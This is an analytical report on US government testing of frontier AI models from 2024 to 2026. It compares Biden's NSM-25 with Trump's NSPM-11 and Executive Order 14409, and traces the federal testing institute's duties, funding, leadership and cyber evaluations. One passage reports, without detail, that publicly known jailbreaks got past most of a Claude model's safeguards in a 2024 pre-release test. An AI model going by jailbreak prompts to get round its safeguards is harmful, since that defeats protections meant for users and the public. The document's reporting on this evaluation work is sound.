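NSPM-11 has 15 addressees, against 26 for NSM-25. It omits the Commerce Department, whose testing institute had led seven of the 24 tasks in section 3.3 of NSM-25, as well as the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation. It covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and its provisions chiefly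 concern the government as a customer for AI. Agencies must get the newest models quickly and from several suppliers. Suppliers must not be able to switch off or materially change a system that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves.

### The testing that NSPM-11 keeps

The word "testing" appears in both memoranda, often with different meanings. If an agency wanted a model to plan supply routes, testers under NSPM-11 would ask whether the model was reliable and secure, whether it could cope with unexpected conditions, and whether staff could correct it when it went wrong. Testers under section 3.3 would have asked whether a criminal could use the same model to break into an electricity company. A model could do well on the NSPM-11 questions and still be dangerous if a criminal used it.

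In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Defense Department, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security, including ways to verify high-security AI systems. This is the closest equivalent to Biden's order that the NSA build a capacity for classified cyber testing. Biden specified that those tests should measure how far a misused model could speed up an attack, but NSPM-11 does not mention misuse by attackers as something to measure.

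The AI test range does not yet exist. White House officials had 90 days to write a roadmap for computing resources, which should include setting up a range "for national security use cases" if money is available. The range could eventually host tests for dangerous capabilities, since it would provide secure computers on which to run models, but nothing in the public text requires it to.

Joint red-teaming comes closest to the older programme because it involves companies directly. The Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies through the AI Security Center, which Biden had chosen for classified cyber tests. The partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises, but their stated purpose is to protect American models from theft and from malicious distillation, in which an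 outsider trains a rival model on another model's answers. Such an exercise might reveal what a model could do for an attacker, or it could consist entirely of attempts to break into the company's computers.

In the section on contracts, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the permitted reasons. An agency in dispute with a company could therefore keep a contract that let it examine the company's models.

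Nguyen and Horowitz interpret the change differently in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, writes that Biden's approach sent frontier testing through NIST while Trump's brings it in-house. This describes NSPM-11's focus well, but it wrongly suggests that testing moved from NIST to the agencies. NSM-25 already required national security agencies to evaluate the systems they might use, and Trump renewed that requirement. The institute had a separate job, looking for dangers in models whether or not the government wanted to buy them, and NSPM-11 assigned that job to no one.

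Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write Biden-era policy, sees more continuity than change. The argument rests mostly on accountability for military AI, where the two memoranda are close, and doesn't extend to section 3.3. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no reference to chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, and no order to test frontier models before their developers release them. It also drops the yearly reports to the President on dangerous capabilities and the rule that agencies send their test results to the institute. The part of section 3.3 that most clearly survives is the requirement that agencies give priority to research on making AI reliable and robust.

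### The classified annexes and the effect of repeal

Biden's memorandum had a classified annex that covered sensitive matters, including countering adversaries' use of AI. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a new annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. He could use it to tell the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risk, or to give the National Security Agency a list of models to examine, without the public knowing. Biden put even his classified testing tasks in the public text, so such orders need not be secret, but Trump did not have to do the same. Outsiders can conclude only that NSPM-11 has no public order for this work.

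The work did not necessarily stop with the repeal. Agencies can do some things without a presidential memorandum, and NSPM-11 includes the usual clause preserving their legal powers. The testing institute's first agreements with AI companies predated NSM-25 and did not depend on it. The plan's recommendation to evaluate frontier models also remained in place, and the White House listed the plan among Trump's achievements on the day it announced the repeal.

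The deadlines for all thirteen dated tasks had passed by the time Trump repealed the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The last, for guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer, had passed seven weeks earlier. Agencies kept whatever they had built to meet the deadlines and no longer had to complete any overdue tasks. The repeal also ended their continuing duties, such as sharing test results within 30 days and maintaining the capacity to test models before release. Agencies no longer had to write the next yearly reports to the President on what the tests had found, which would have been due by 21 July 2026.

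## The federal testing institute and its access to companies' models

Trump's repeal of NSM-25 ended the testing institute's duties under that memorandum but did not close the institute. The Biden administration had set it up within NIST in 2023, before the memorandum, and by June 2026 its staff had worked for a year under a newer list of duties from the Commerce Secretary. Both the memorandum and the plan put this office at the centre of government testing, so the effect of either document depends largely on whether the office has money, staff and models to test.

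### Two lists of duties

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become CAISI, seven weeks before the plan appeared. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the institute inside NIST and gave it six duties. Because NSM-25 was still in force, the institute had two overlapping sets of duties for the next year, one from Biden and one from Lutnick. Its staff probably paid more attention to Lutnick's, since he headed their department.

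| Duty under NSM-25 | Duty under Lutnick's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for AI companies on voluntary testing, before and after release | Main government contact for industry on testing and joint research | Kept, without the reference to release |
| Lead voluntary unclassified testing before release | Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations | Mostly kept; timing not mentioned |
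| Cover cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks, and others as appropriate | Focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Autonomy no longer named |
| Pursue tests of at least two models by 22 April 2025 | None | Target dropped |
| Guidance for developers on measuring and managing misuse and other risks | Guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help with voluntary standards | Partly kept |
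| Benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and coding | Evaluate the capabilities of American and foreign systems; develop evaluation methods | Mostly kept |
| Warn developers when the government finds a model dangerous | None | Possible through the main-contact role |
| Receive other agencies' test results within 30 days | Coordinate with other agencies on methods and evaluations | Coordination kept, deadline dropped |
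| Report to the President every year | None | Dropped |
| None | Assess foreign systems for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour | New |
| None | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and seek American dominance of AI standards | New |

Lutnick's June statement kept the core of the institute's job. It explicitly makes the institute the main contact, a role the plan only implied, and the lead on unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its list of tasks does not mention testing before release, but the institute had been getting early access through voluntary agreements with developers, so the omission did not necessarily change what testers did.

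The phrase "demonstrable risks" could matter more. Read narrowly, it would limit testers to dangers for which there is already good evidence, even though testing is one of the main ways to find such evidence. The statement did not require the institute to read the phrase that way.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is fair for testing but not for reporting, since Lutnick did not ask for anything like the yearly account to the President. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, still listed the duties Lutnick had set as the institute's tasks.

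### The agreements and joint tests of 2024

Access to companies' models was the most valuable thing the institute inherited. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covering both access and joint safety research. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July 2026 that the memoranda left out the other leading developers and did not require anyone to publish the test findings.

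The institute soon used its access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. It ran the tests with its British counterpart, then also called the AI Safety Institute and now the AI Security Institute. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* introduced the Sonnet results, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the methods in a technical report.

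Engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes tested o1 on cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. The two teams ran separate tests designed to complement each other. NIST reported that they gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release, the timing Biden's memorandum had asked for.

Some of the tests used agents, which are programs that let a model operate tools, such as a computer's command line, and use each result to select its next step. A model working this way may fail an exercise on one attempt and solve it on another, so testers repeat the exercises.

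The two teams also compared o1 with the older models o1-preview, GPT-4o, and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best of the older models solved 35%. The exercises are stand-ins for real attacks, so the 45% score is hard to interpret alone, but the gap gives some idea of what a new model would add to the tools attackers already have. NIST cautioned that the comparisons could show only relative improvement.

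In the Claude test, the American team also tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Most got past the built-in safeguards it tested.

These tests nearly fulfilled Biden's order to test, by April 2025, at least two models before their release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so only the o1 test clearly falls within the period. That test covered three areas but not chemical weapons, which were on Biden's list of dangers. The institute may have filled these gaps with unpublished tests, and the order only told it to "pursue" testing.

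Joint work with Britain continued after the change of president. In July 2026 the American and British institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted the assessment in a letter to Lutnick. It is good evidence that the institutes could still work together, but the test did not depend on a company's cooperation because anyone can obtain Kimi K3.

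### The taskforce and the unfinished guidance

In November 2024, four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The first members included the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. The taskforce gave the institute's testers, whose work was unclassified, a regular way to work with people who knew about weapons and had access to classified information.

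Lutnick did not mention the taskforce in his statement, but he told CAISI to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office to develop and run tests. The taskforce's function therefore formally continued, with a similar membership. It is much less clear whether the taskforce itself kept meeting. Agencies can coordinate through occasional calls without a standing group, but they are then more likely to duplicate work or miss each other's findings.

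By June 2026 at least one Republican senator seems to have thought this cooperation was at risk. In a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that the government could serve AI companies better by letting the National Security Agency and CAISI work together.

The guidance for developers fared worse. NIST's draft, NIST AI 800-1, advised companies on how to anticipate misuse of a model, measure its dangerous capabilities and decide whether their safeguards were good enough. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, NIST issued a second draft, which added material on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. The draft covered much of what the memorandum required by 22 April.

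NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. Companies can still use the draft, and a final text would have been voluntary too. But the draft dates from January 2025, so it does not cover nearly two years of new models and testing methods. Lutnick asked for guidelines on the security of AI systems, which might cover how to stop an intruder from tampering with a model but not what a paying customer could do with it.

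### Money and staff

The institute has always been small. *US AI Safety Institute*, from the secondary reference site EA Crux Project, gives its initial budget as $10 million in March 2024. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News and dated 8 November 2026, gives the same yearly figure. If both are right, the budget did not grow while frontier models improved greatly and the institute made agreements with more developers.

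*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives a higher estimate of about $15 million for the year. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which is spread over two years. The loan also explains why the two accounts differ in how they compare the institute with its British counterpart. The Associated Press says the American budget is about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

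According to Transformer, the British institute also had more than three times as many staff as the American one. The American institute still had a strong reputation for expertise, and its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research on frontier models. But a few testers, however good, cannot examine many models in depth at the same time, especially when each model needs separate work on hacking, biology and chemistry.

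Members of Congress have proposed more money for the institute. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed at that stage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected the smaller sum to let the institute do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" of its existing work.

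### Leadership

Elizabeth Kelly, whom the Biden administration appointed as director in February 2024, left in February 2025. The most disruptive changes came in 2026.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the institute, then replaced Burns within days with Chris Fall. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the switch happened while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. Khanna, however, wrote that the administration ousted Burns after four days, and Transformer reported that the White House intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

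Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A department spokesperson told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as the institute's acting director, but did not explain why Fall had left. Raman still held both jobs in November.

As acting director, Raman can keep tests running but also has to manage the rest of NIST. A temporary head is in a weaker position to ask for money or to object when officials ignore a finding. Companies also have less reason to rely on a director's assurances about how the government will use their models if that director may soon leave.

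In autumn 2026 the institute was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Unlike Lutnick's renaming in 2025, this one does not seem to have come with a new list of duties.

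### The halt to public reports

The clearest change in the institute's work came in June 2026, when Trump officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the explanation that the pause would last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier.

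That order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a practice network could help attackers, and a company may share more with testers who will not embarrass it in public. Budd accepted the need to protect sensitive systems but asked the White House to let the institute publish where possible, because companies and outside researchers build on its methods.

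The halt was partial, since NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Khanna complained in August that reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Three months later, the Associated Press said the institute had stopped publishing its research.

NSM-25 did not require public reports, so the institute could have met all its testing duties without publishing anything. But Trump ended the memorandum's yearly reports to the President in the same week that news of the publication halt came out. Since then, no public order has required the institute to report its findings regularly to anyone, and outsiders have had much less information for judging whether it is doing its job.

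### New agreements and the order to Anthropic

The institute gained testing partners under Trump. By May 2026 its website described agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which would bring the total to five companies if the 2024 agreements were still in effect. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section about the three newer agreements that month without explanation. The removal made it harder to check which companies had agreed to what, but it did not by itself cancel the agreements, and in July the administration still expected the institute to play a "crucial" part in its voluntary standards for AI models.

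Anthropic evidently also kept working with the institute, though its relations with the rest of the government were much worse. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In a letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis and called the requirement a significant new use of export controls on AI.

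The Congressional Research Service described the result more bluntly, saying the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The two descriptions are compatible because export controls restrict what foreign nationals can receive, and a company that sells access to anyone with an account may find it very hard to exclude them.

The testing institute had apparently tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Transformer's account describes a struggle among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks, business leaders and others, in which the test results seem to have had little influence. The institute also played only a minor part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

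These interventions also make it harder to call the testing voluntary. A company may legally decline to hand over a model, but it now knows that the government can restrict a release by other means. Companies could become more cooperative if they hope early testing will reassure officials, or more guarded if they fear a worrying result will be used to block the product. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance.

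The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. The senators said the policy was creating uncertainty for industry and national security. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), is addressed to six senior officials in the White House and three departments, none of whom worked at NIST or its testing institute.

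### American testers before British ones

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request and said it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

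A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this was already policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. The company said it was working with the American government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

The request partly reflects how seriously the White House now takes testing. The 2025 plan did not recommend examining models before release, but a year later officials were insisting on examining them first. If a model can find serious weaknesses in American networks, there is an obvious reason to repair them before more people can use it.

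The American and British institutes jointly tested Claude and o1 in 2024, and the British institute has far more money and staff. Transformer found that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by British testers and none discovered by the American institute. This doesn't prove that the American tests were worse, because their findings may have stayed secret. But if the British institute has to wait for the smaller American one to finish, its results may come too late for a developer to fix a problem before release. The American government would also lose some useful second opinions.

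### The White House Accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, days after the dispute with Britain became public, the leaders of large AI companies met Trump and agreed to voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

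Deadlines for the commitments were set on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These deadlines apply to companies, whereas Biden's deadlines in section 3.3 applied to agencies. An internal safety team can see a model throughout its development, and an outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, which government testers with a few weeks' access usually cannot do. Neither can replace the institute. The auditors will work for the companies that hire them and may not have the secret information needed to judge a weapons risk.

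As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. One option is Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, which would require large developers to use auditors licensed by the testing institute, though companies could still ignore an auditor's advice.

### Closer to the White House

The institute's place in government was changing at the same time. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Under the plan, they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report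 informally to a White House office.

Supporters argue that this could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, because in June the institute had expertise and recent test results, but most of the people deciding what to do about Anthropic's models worked elsewhere. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions. A warning about a dangerous model is more likely to have an effect if the person giving it already works with the President's advisers.

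Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should carry out policy. A tester who reports to officials responsible for American dominance in AI might hesitate to tell them that a leading American model is unsafe. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because its main mission is economic growth, so the institute would not have been fully independent had it stayed there.

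Biden also wanted the White House to see test results, but through a yearly report whose contents NSM-25 prescribed. Informal reporting has no prescribed contents, and if a senior official discourages a line of testing in conversation, Congress or a later administration may have no document to examine.

So far the drawbacks of White House involvement are easier to see than the benefits. The Information reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute around April 2026. In the months that followed, publication was halted, Fall resigned, and the institute had little say in the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The arrangement did not necessarily cause any of this, and the critics were describing a danger, not a known case of an altered result. But White House involvement had not yet given the institute a permanent director or a larger regular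 budget.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the institute's role into law, so a future Commerce Secretary or president could no longer abolish that role with a press release or an order. The bill would also commission a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and have greater powers. The institute would do much the same work as now, so it would still depend on developers agreeing to share their models.

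## Tests for cyberattack capability

Cyberattack is the danger for which the Trump administration eventually wrote its own testing order. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role in this work and the testing institute a minor one, whereas Biden had wanted both to have major roles.

### The division of work in 2024

Biden's memorandum assigned unclassified cyber tests to the AI Safety Institute and classified ones to the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The memorandum set a deadline of 21 February 2025 for "rapid systematic classified testing".

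According to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*, the agency's then director, Paul Nakasone, originally set up the center to study threats to AI systems and to help the military and its suppliers get more secure ones. Protecting a model from hackers is a different job from finding out what hackers could do with it. But the NSA also employs people who break into foreign networks, and no civilian office has much of that expertise.

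The classified tests were to measure how far a misused model "could accelerate offensive cyber operations". A tester could give two equally skilled teams the same target, such as a copy of a power company's network, and let only one team use the model. If the team without it needs three weeks to get in and the other needs four days, the model has saved an attacker more than two weeks. The institute could run that experiment too, but the NSA could make it more realistic by using secret information, such as the methods of foreign hackers or software flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

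### What the plan kept

The AI Action Plan still identifies cyberattack capability as a danger, but AGORA's copy of the plan does not name the NSA. The agency is an obvious source of the "relevant expertise" that the institute is to draw on, yet it is covered only by general labels such as "national security agencies". The plan does not call for classified tests of cyber capability.

Most of the plan's cybersecurity recommendations concern defence. It predicts that better coding models will help both attackers and defenders, and it recommends that owners of critical infrastructure adopt defensive AI tools, since many of these owners have little money. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, approved of the plan's emphasis on evaluating frontier models and the close work with developers this would involve.

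From July 2025 to June 2026, then, the only public presidential order giving the NSA this particular testing job was still Biden's.

### What is public about the tests

OpenAI's o1 scored 45% on the institute's hacking exercises. That public result is still useful, though the model is now two years old. Newer results have been harder to find since officials paused the institute's public reports in June 2026.

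The NSA does not appear to have published a score for any model, which is to be expected of classified testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agency met its February 2025 deadline. The 2026 order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified process. This is weak evidence that they had no suitable process already, because officials often use such language when they mean to expand an existing one.

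Press reports give a partial view of the NSA's work with Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported that the agency was among 40 organisations with access, and that its staff were using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing it with their other tools. A month later, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) described Anthropic engineers helping the agency use the model in its own hacking operations. By August, according to New York Times reporting cited in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026), the NSA was trying Mythos against the defences of American military networks. It was also assessing whether the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

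These were mostly trials by a customer checking whether the product worked. They still answer much of Biden's question, because an agency that learns how much Mythos speeds up its own hackers also learns how much it might speed up someone else's. But the NSA now benefits from the capability it has to judge, so it might prefer a powerful model that few people can use to one whose developer has removed the dangerous skill. The institute never had this conflict of interest, though nothing public suggests that the NSA's has affected a test.

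Models are outgrowing the unclassified tests. Once two models can each solve every exercise in a set, their scores are identical even if one is a far better hacker. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". In late June the testing company Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, released a harder set. It covers tasks such as running code on a remote machine, gaining administrator privileges and reaching a restricted network.

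### Mythos and the postponed order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, in April 2026. The model could find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which shortens the preparation for an attack. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company did not release it to the public because it could be misused, but OpenAI and others soon had models with similar abilities.

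The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, disputes that this was a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test on which the best models then scored roughly 60%. The forecasters expected 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. This evidence is indirect because the test measures programming rather than hacking, but the two skills overlap a good deal. If the Forum is right, the government had reason to prepare well before April 2026, and a working NSA testing programme by February 2025 would have been well timed.

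American defenders could also expect to have such models to themselves for only a limited time. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IAPS, put China's AI developers seven or eight months behind the American frontier. On that estimate, they would match the first Mythos around the end of 2026.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for the order on 21 May, but Trump called it off about three hours beforehand (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributed the cancellation to last-minute lobbying by technology billionaires. However, OpenAI reportedly supported the order, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*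 (2026) described technology companies as broadly in favour of testing.

The length of the government's preview was probably the most contentious part. The Washington Times (2026) described a period of up to 90 days before a developer released a model even to its partners, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least 90 days" before release. Either way, the program would have been voluntary. A source told Axios that such a long preview might stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. A similar dispute arose with Britain in September.

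The order Trump signed twelve days later set the period at 30 days. Much of the rest was already in the draft wording reproduced by PPC Land, including the three lead agencies, the classified process and the 60 days to build it. Tech Policy Press noted that both versions rule out mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The visible concession made to get the order signed was the loss of about two months of possible testing time for each model.

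### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the testing to three lead agencies: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to complete two tasks.

One task was to create a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests that measure a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The category is much narrower than the memorandum's "frontier model", which depended on general ability, because it excludes a model that is mediocre at hacking even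 if it is brilliant in another field, such as virology.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose a company wants banks and electricity companies to have a model on 1 October and the public to have it on 1 November. The government could get it at the beginning of September, about two months before the public. The wording applies less clearly to a company that plans no partner stage, and the order does not specify what should happen then.

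The partner stage also reflects a change in the purpose of early testing. Trump's order does not repeat Biden's instruction to give developers feedback before release, and instead has agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Most of the order is about strengthening the defenses of potential targets. CISA must make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for users such as rural hospitals and community banks. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Both approaches make sense. Fixing a model does little good if a rival will publish a similar one next year, but fixing networks takes longer than most developers are willing to wait.

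The order contains very little about the testing institute. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about individual models. Yet the institute already had the agreements. In a briefing, the accounting firm EY dates the announcement of the newest ones to 5 May, four weeks before the order, and describes the order as formalising a review that some developers had already accepted.

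The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) called the order "light-touch". Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warned in the heading of its note that the voluntary framework had "mandatory implications".

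### The framework that the White House kept private

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that companies first saw the details of the final version at staff-level meetings on 4 August, and it expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way.

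The order makes the benchmark classified but does not require the framework to be secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order does not require publication either. The White House kept the framework private. The official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that:

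- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either;
- it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and modify, and does not restrict them after release;
- during the 30 days, companies or agencies would keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit employees' access and log who used it;
- officials from several offices would take part in the review.

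Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves developers less time to make changes.

If the leak is accurate, the framework differs from the order in two ways. It covers "national security risks", which is broader than cyber capability, so officials could conceivably use it to examine a model for biological dangers, though the order provides no benchmark for them. It also excludes open models, which the order does not. The exclusion fits the 2025 plan, which let developers choose between open and closed release and wanted the government to encourage open models. But it is hard to defend as a way to catch dangerous hacking capabilities early. The government can test an open model after release, but by then attackers have it too, and nobody can withdraw it as a company could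 withdraw a closed model.

The White House's refusal to publish its framework for evaluating AI models drew objections from several directions. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described rules known only to a select group of companies. Nolan (2026) reported critics' fears that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind a result. In September, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right had asked for publication, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

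The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had not done so by 13 October either, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*. It does not appear to have published the framework since.

### The order and the memorandum compared

| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
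|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Cyberattack, along with nuclear, chemical, biological and autonomy risks | Cyberattack only |
| Lead agencies | Testing institute for unclassified tests, NSA for classified ones | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Models | Frontier models, with no exception for open ones | Models above a secret cyber threshold; framework reportedly excludes open ones |
| Access | Voluntary, with no set period | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
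| Deadlines | NSA capability by 21 February 2025; institute to pursue tests of two models by 22 April 2025 | Benchmark and framework by 1 August 2026 |
| Who learns the results | Developers and officials; yearly report to the President | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Publicity | Tasks public; no duty to publish results | Order public; benchmark and threshold classified; framework unpublished |

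On testing before release, Trump's policy in June 2026 was closer to Biden's memorandum than to his own advisers' plan.

### Whether cyber testing came back stronger

There is a good case that government testing for cyberattack capability expanded after 2024. That year, the AI Safety Institute had agreements with two companies and an instruction to "pursue" tests of two models. By August 2026, a voluntary procedure covered any closed model whose hacking skills crossed a threshold. An intelligence agency decided which models crossed it, and the White House had held up releases over the question. That month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." A senior NSA official would probably not have said this about Biden's programme, which had attracted little attention outside the field.

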